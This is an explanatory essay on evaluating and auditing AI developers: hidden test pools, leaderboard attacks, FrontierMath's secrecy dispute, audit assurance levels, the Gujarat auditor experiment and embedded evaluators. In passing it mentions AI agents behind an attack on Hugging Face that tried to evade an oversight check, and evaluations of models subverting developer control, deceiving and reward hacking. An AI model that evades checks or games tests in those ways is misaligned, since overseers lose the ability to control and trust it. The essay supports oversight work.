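Suppose four abilities matter equally: maths, programming, translation and medical advice. The developer has 16 units of training effort, and x units spent on an ability produce a score of 25√x points. An even split gives 50 points in each. If the evaluator publishes a test of maths and programming only, the developer does best by putting 8 units into each of those. Its test score rises to 71, but it scores zero in the other two abilities, so its average over all four falls to 35. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's employees neglect unmeasured work for the same reason.)

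Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a published, fixed test leaves something out, there is some set of tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. But an incomplete test doesn't always fail. Testing only maths and programming would be enough if the model that was best at those two also happened to be the best overall.

### Why a hidden pool can help

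Now suppose the evaluator keeps its pool of tasks secret and scores the model on one task drawn at random. If the developer thinks all four abilities are equally likely to be tested, its best choice is to put 4 units into each, and the average returns to 50. This works even if the pool contains only maths and programming, because the developer's choice depends on what it believes is in the pool.

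For the same reason, drawing at random is not enough without secrecy. A developer who knew that the pool contained only maths and programming would train for only those two. A partly correct guess also does some damage. If the developer puts the chances at 40% each for maths and programming and 10% each for the others, it spends about 7.5 units on each of the first two and half a unit on each of the rest, and the average is 43.

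Truong and colleagues prove that the value lost in this way is at most

4B·TV(µ, π)

where µ is the set of weights that reflect what matters to society and π is the developer's beliefs about what the test will contain. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. In the example, each of the four beliefs differs from the correct 25% by 15 points, so TV is 0.3. B is 100 points, and the bound is 120.

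The actual loss was 7 points. The bound is useless here because it exceeds B, and no loss can be larger than B. It is informative only when TV is below a quarter. A slightly more careful version of the same proof halves the bound to 2B·TV, or 60 points, still far above the actual loss. The result is most useful in the ideal case, where the developer's beliefs match society's priorities and nothing is lost.

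The outcome therefore depends on the developer's beliefs about the evaluator. A developer that thinks the evaluator is unimaginative will train narrowly, however well the evaluator guards the pool. Truong and colleagues concede that these beliefs are not always measurable or consistent. The model also assumes that the developer cares only about its expected score.

### Noise and leaks

A score based on one task is very noisy. If a model's scores across the task pool have a variance of σ², its average score on k randomly drawn tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, as long as k is a small fraction of the pool. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 points for one task, 9.5 for ten and 3 for a hundred.

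But in the model, the developer sees which tasks came up in each round, so a larger k also reveals the pool faster. Truong and colleagues show that with N tasks in all, the loss after t rounds is at most

4B·kt/(kt + N)

Since the loss can't exceed B, this bound is informative only while kt is below N/3. With 1,000 tasks, that means 33 rounds at ten tasks per round, or 333 rounds at one. A weekly leaderboard that used ten tasks per round would therefore have some guarantee for less than eight months. Halving the bound, as above, makes this about three times as long. After that, the design may still work, but the theorem no longer gives an informative bound.

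The proof assumes that the developer knows every task that matters and starts with beliefs that match society's priorities. In this model, leaks are harmful only because the evaluator's pool of tasks is unrepresentative. If the pool covered every task in the right proportions, a developer who learned its contents would know exactly what society wanted.

An evaluator can counteract the leaks by adding the kinds of task that its pool lacks. It can find these gaps through user complaints, reports of incidents or a review of which languages and skills the pool covers. If it shifts a share ρ of the test's weight towards such gaps in each round, Truong and colleagues suggest using

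k = σρN/(√(ρN) − σ)

tasks per round, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.3, N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this gives about three tasks. The standard error would then be 17 points, far too large to rank models that are close together. The formula simply adds the variance to a bound on the lost value, as if a unit of each were equally bad, so an evaluator who needs precise rankings would choose a larger k and accept more leakage.

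Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a semisynthetic experiment, which combined real data with simulated behaviour. They used 48 AI test-takers' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question relied on them. They built a pool of 400 tasks from these and simulated an evaluator who knew only 90 of the tasks, which covered four of the eight skills. Publishing more of the 90 tasks never made up for the missing skills. With a hidden pool, simulated developers who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. But no real developers took part, so the experiment can't show whether companies would respond this way.

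Another simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), found that hidden tasks narrowed the gap between scores and simulated consumers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. In those cases, the hidden tasks gave more credit to abilities that developers were already concentrating on. Evaluators therefore need to choose the contents of hidden tests as carefully as those of public ones.

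### The Ladder

Participants can also learn about hidden answers from their own scores if they can submit many times. This is a problem for Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions where people submit predicted answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many random lists of answers and keeps those that score above 50%. The attacker then answers each question the way most of the kept lists do. Each kept list is right only slightly more often than chance, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would raise the score on 4,000 hidden answers from 50% to about 61%. The attacker would still score 50% on new questions.

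Their remedy is to give participants less feedback. The Ladder works as follows:

1. The host sets a step size, for example one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a list, and the host scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than one step, the host rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the host repeats the old best score.
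5. The host waits for the next submission and goes back to step 2.

If the best published score is 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% gets the reply "80%". One that scores 81.4% gets "81%", and a later one that scores 81.8% also gets "81%". An attacker who submits random lists usually gets the same number back and can't tell which lists to keep.

Blum and Hardt prove that under the Ladder, with n hidden answers, k submissions and a suitable step size, the error in the best published score grows no faster than the cube root of (log(k)/n). Under Kaggle's usual method, an attacker can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by 10 but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 26%. In another version of the Ladder, the host doesn't have to choose a step size, and a new submission must beat the old best by more than s/√n, where s is the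 standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two.

Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the ranking of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions, and the result was almost the same as Kaggle's. A few of the top ten changed places, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result shows the Ladder does little harm when nobody is gaming the leaderboard. The evidence that it stops gaming comes from the proof and from simulated attacks.

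The Ladder hides real improvements that are smaller than a step, and participants can weaken it by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Halving the error requires about eight times as many answers.

It would also have removed little of the advantage companies gained by testing many variants on Chatbot Arena, because choosing the luckiest of 27 variants doesn't require feedback along the way. It can't help with a public benchmark that developers run themselves, because it needs a host who keeps the answers and does the scoring.

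### New tasks

Another way to prevent memorisation is to keep writing new questions. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, updates its tasks every month from recent sources, so a model released before an update can't have trained on the new tasks. LiveCodeBench also collects new programming problems and records when each one appeared, which lets testers use only problems newer than a model's training data.

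In the model by Truong and colleagues, only new kinds of task give a developer a reason to broaden its training. New questions of the same kind don't stop it from specialising in that kind. For example, a monthly set of new algebra problems can show whether an AI system has memorised last month's answers, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the system's medical advice.

Somebody also has to check the new tasks and fit them into the test. Truong and colleagues report that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Rushing this work would let more faulty tasks into the test.

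Scores from different months are also hard to compare. Suppose one model scores 60% in May and another scores 64% in June. If June's tasks are five points easier, the first model is slightly better. Testers can check by running the first model on June's tasks, but they have to pay for the extra runs, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

### Several measures and a second score

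Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that combining measures helps when honest work is the easiest way to raise all of them. An evaluator can apply this by mixing public and hidden tests. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses such mixtures for organisations that jointly train a model without sharing their data. If public tests make up 40% of the total score and a participant gains 20 points on them by gaming, its total rises by 8 points. The evaluator can also reveal less about the hidden tests by giving each participant its own results privately and restricting comparisons with others. But the hidden tests protect the total only if participants can't game them too.

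All these tests may still accept bad work if their automatic checks are weak. People can catch some of it by reading what the model did, and the evaluator can publish the result as a second score. METR did this when it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic score but only about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgement.

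Reviewing a random sample of passing patches saves time. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 programming tasks, for an automatic score of 80%. Reviewers read 80 of the 400 passing patches and reject 20, or a quarter, so the reviewed score is 60%, with a sampling margin of error of about seven points either way. At half an hour per patch, the review takes 40 hours instead of 200. The margin doesn't include inconsistency between reviewers, which was considerable among METR's maintainers.

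The two scores are more useful together than alone because the automatic score is easy to produce and anyone can repeat it, while the reviewed score shows how much of it to believe. Dreadnode's separate pass rates with and without cheating serve the same purpose.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Readers can discount a score only if they know what is wrong with it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail should state:

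- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- what the tests require that the task descriptions don't mention;
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its overall findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks. In the earlier example of two models, this would put the model that is better at programming back in first place.

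Companies already publish some warnings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Readers can't tell from the note how many points to take off. A second score that excluded the suspect tasks would give them a better idea.

An audit trail doesn't stop a developer from gaming a benchmark, but it makes gaming less profitable if buyers look at the cleaner score. It takes many hours of expert work to produce and may help developers target the test, although stating a hidden requirement in the task description also makes the test fairer.

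Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for competitors' models and didn't describe how it had made or checked the tasks. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, have also advertised scores on their own tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI was building more non-public tests when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Competitors can't memorise such a test, but the company that owns it chooses the tasks, the harness and which results to publish. Readers would still have to trust the company if it wrote its own audit trail.

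### Who keeps the secret?

An independent organisation can keep the test instead. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) describe software they built for this. A developer uploads its model, and the software runs it on data the developer never sees and reports only the overall results. Their example tests how well models recognise people's names from different languages. A developer might learn that its model does badly on Somali names, but not which names it missed, so it has to address the general weakness rather than just fix those names. Chadda and colleagues accept that this may also hide specific faults the developer would need to know about.

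Companies are often unwilling to hand over their most valuable models. An evaluator then has to send its questions to the company's own servers, where staff could find them in the logs. Some companies offer access without logs, but the evaluator has to take their word for it.

The keeper may also have ties to a company it tests, as Epoch AI did with its maths benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company could see the unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

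The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and had avoided discussing them even by email. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, but would receive only the problems for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had also needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

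Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the forum post, saying that the lack of transparency had been a mistake and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing, though one of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could keep the promise and still gain an advantage by testing many experimental models on the problems and continuing with whichever did best. Its competitors couldn't do this, so even a modest benefit could distort the comparison between companies.

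There are also arguments in Epoch AI's favour. Expert-level problems are expensive, and one commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before it agreed to work with OpenAI. Besiroglu argued that AI companies themselves benefit from a test that nobody has trained on. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on new problems.

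Epoch AI later used the held-back solutions to check another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. By then OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of these and 42% of the other 53. In the hardest tier, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had, solving 25% of those 28 compared with 55% of the 20 OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

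There is no clear sign that access raised the score, but 53 problems are too few to rule out an effect. The 10-point difference in the main set has a margin of error of about 15 points. Epoch AI would have needed roughly 160 held-back problems for a difference of that size to be statistically significant, and each one would have cost money to write and check.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so outsiders couldn't have found most of the errors that its review uncovered in 2026. But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it thoroughly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI released its audit.

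An evaluator could publish tasks after retiring them, so that outsiders can check past scores. This uses up the pool of tasks and gives developers more information about what the remaining ones are like. An evaluator can also disclose who pays for a test and who can see it without revealing any tasks. Epoch AI has promised to give contributors this information before they start work on its future benchmarks.

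## Audits and expert judgement

Even a well-designed test covers only the model a company hands over, often just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Companies may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on their procedures, such as whether their monitoring covers every model in use. Auditors can examine these procedures because they see information companies don't publish.

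METR had some of this access when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Benchmark scores rarely come with such a statement from someone who has seen what was left out.

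### Whether audits escape Goodhart's law

Auditors can change their questions after they see what a company has prepared, which makes it harder for the company to prepare only for show. If two companies have published the same conditions for halting a dangerous project, an auditor can interview the people who would give the order to halt and check what each company did the last time a test went badly.

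But the company can still try to influence the auditor. It can choose a lenient one, restrict what the auditor sees or delay the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that companies optimise for rigid standards, as Goodhart's law predicts, but shop around for a favourable opinion when standards are loose. It proposes keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change as AI does. This makes audits harder to prepare for, but it doesn't give an auditor any reason to report bad news.

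### Auditing the whole company

An audit can be accurate about one model and still mislead people about the company. The best-known product may be tightly controlled while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Customers may also get different settings from those the auditors tested. Or a company may protect its public service well but store its models insecurely, and a thief who copies a model can run it without the safeguards.

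Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine an AI company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for some of its computing power may have used it for an undisclosed training run.

The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could therefore establish with high confidence that a company is careless.

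| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of one system, through a programming interface; some internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the inner workings of key systems; test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Months at least | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled, if nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
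| AAL-3 (high) | All models, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident computing records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Even determined deception would come to light | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 auditors can miss dangerous abilities that only thorough elicitation would bring out. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that customers get the same model the auditors examined. This can expose carelessness or selectively chosen results. AAL-4 is meant for situations with very little trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

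In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current audits reached AAL-1, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first to do so. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and said AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more business if companies adopted the proposal.

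### Companies that measure themselves

Companies also announce results that no outsider has checked. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic chose the definition of leading, and its own models did the rating, as it acknowledged. The same month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

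Both claims may be accurate. It isn't obvious whether a company would want to inflate such a figure to impress investors or understate it to reassure regulators. The figures matter because Anthropic has to judge how much AI is speeding up its research to know whether it has reached one of its own safety thresholds.

Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed an earlier Anthropic argument about automated research. The argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep the unpublished evidence out of the report.

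### The Gujarat experiment

Bringing in outsiders may not help much if the company chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting industrial plants have had to hire auditors since 1996. The auditors measure each plant's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

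1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

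The other plants continued to hire their own auditors, paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. The readings in these plants' audit reports clustered just below the legal limit. According to the backchecks, 29% of the reports falsely put pollution under the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest firms. Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th to the 42nd percentile, and the dirtiest plants improved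 most.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, backchecks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired again.

AI companies differ from these plants in at least two ways. No instrument can measure whether a company's staff feel free to object to a release, whereas a second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. An AI company has less to fear from a bad report if no regulator can act on it.

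Backchecks would be easier to copy. If outsiders re-rated a random sample of 200 pieces of the work behind Anthropic's 26% and also got 26%, their margin of error would be about six points either way, enough to rule out a true figure of 15%. They would still rely on Anthropic's definition of "leading".

### Who pays for AI audits

AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and AI companies. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors could struggle to stay below that threshold because there are few leading developers, and even an auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues discuss other funding sources, such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk.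 They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

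An evaluator with its own funding still needs access from the company, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they fear they won't be invited back. Random assignment would take the choice of evaluator away from the company, but it requires a pool of qualified auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

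### Paperwork and expert opinion

The British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can rarely observe all the work they are supposed to judge, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want, the auditors certify those records, and the public takes the certification as reassurance about the work.

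This objection applies to much of AI auditing. AAL-1 auditors can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. AAL-2 auditors read release checklists and decision records, which staff can fill in neatly after the real decision. But auditors can also look beyond the paperwork. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff how they actually make decisions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR learned from records of the agents' actions, and would hardly have learned from a safety policy, that OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were trying to evade.

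The same investigation shows how quickly auditors run out of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had six days on site in total and left much of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

Another objection is that experts are inconsistent and biased. Using more experts reduces random disagreement, but it does much less about biases they share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of n experts has a standard deviation of

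σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If experts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five experts' judgements reduces the error to 45% of a single expert's, and averaging fifty reduces it to 14%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, five experts reduce it to 66% and fifty only to 56%. Some correlation is likely in AI evaluation, because the field is small and its members often move between evaluators and AI companies. The same problem affects expert panels such as the one behind the AI Safety Index.

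Auditors can at least measure how inconsistent their verdicts are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and criteria before seeing any results, and that a second team repeat the audit with the same access. If the two teams often disagree, readers will know to put little weight on a single verdict. A bias that both teams share is harder to detect this way. But building a benchmark also involves debatable choices, and critics can dispute an auditor's specific reasons if the auditor publishes them.

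### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports.

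| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | Interviews with approved staff; OpenAI can withhold information, for example to protect trade secrets |
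| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking | Approved models, documents and researchers only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

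Anthropic gives METR more freedom to publish than it gives SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. SecureBio still needs approval to publish.

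Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. An important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it because it is voluntary, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces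 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Evaluators also need staff to be willing to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a copy of a CNBC report, describes the dismissal of three OpenAI employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

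Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if a report describes the company only after the repairs, readers won't learn how well it had been managing the risk on its own.

METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the level also depends on what METR manages to verify. Transluce's six weeks are too short for AAL-2. Apollo Research has enough time, but OpenAI's limits on information and interviews may keep it from checking the company's practices as broadly as AAL-2 requires.

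### What the law requires

All these evaluations depend on the companies' own promises. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is also voluntary, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new programme supports its commitments under the accord.

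The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent external evaluations, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of the developers it covers. California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors, which can help people find out who is doing the auditing but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

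Compulsory audits can still fail if companies choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit every year, and the regulator could close them if they didn't, yet many reports under the old system were false.
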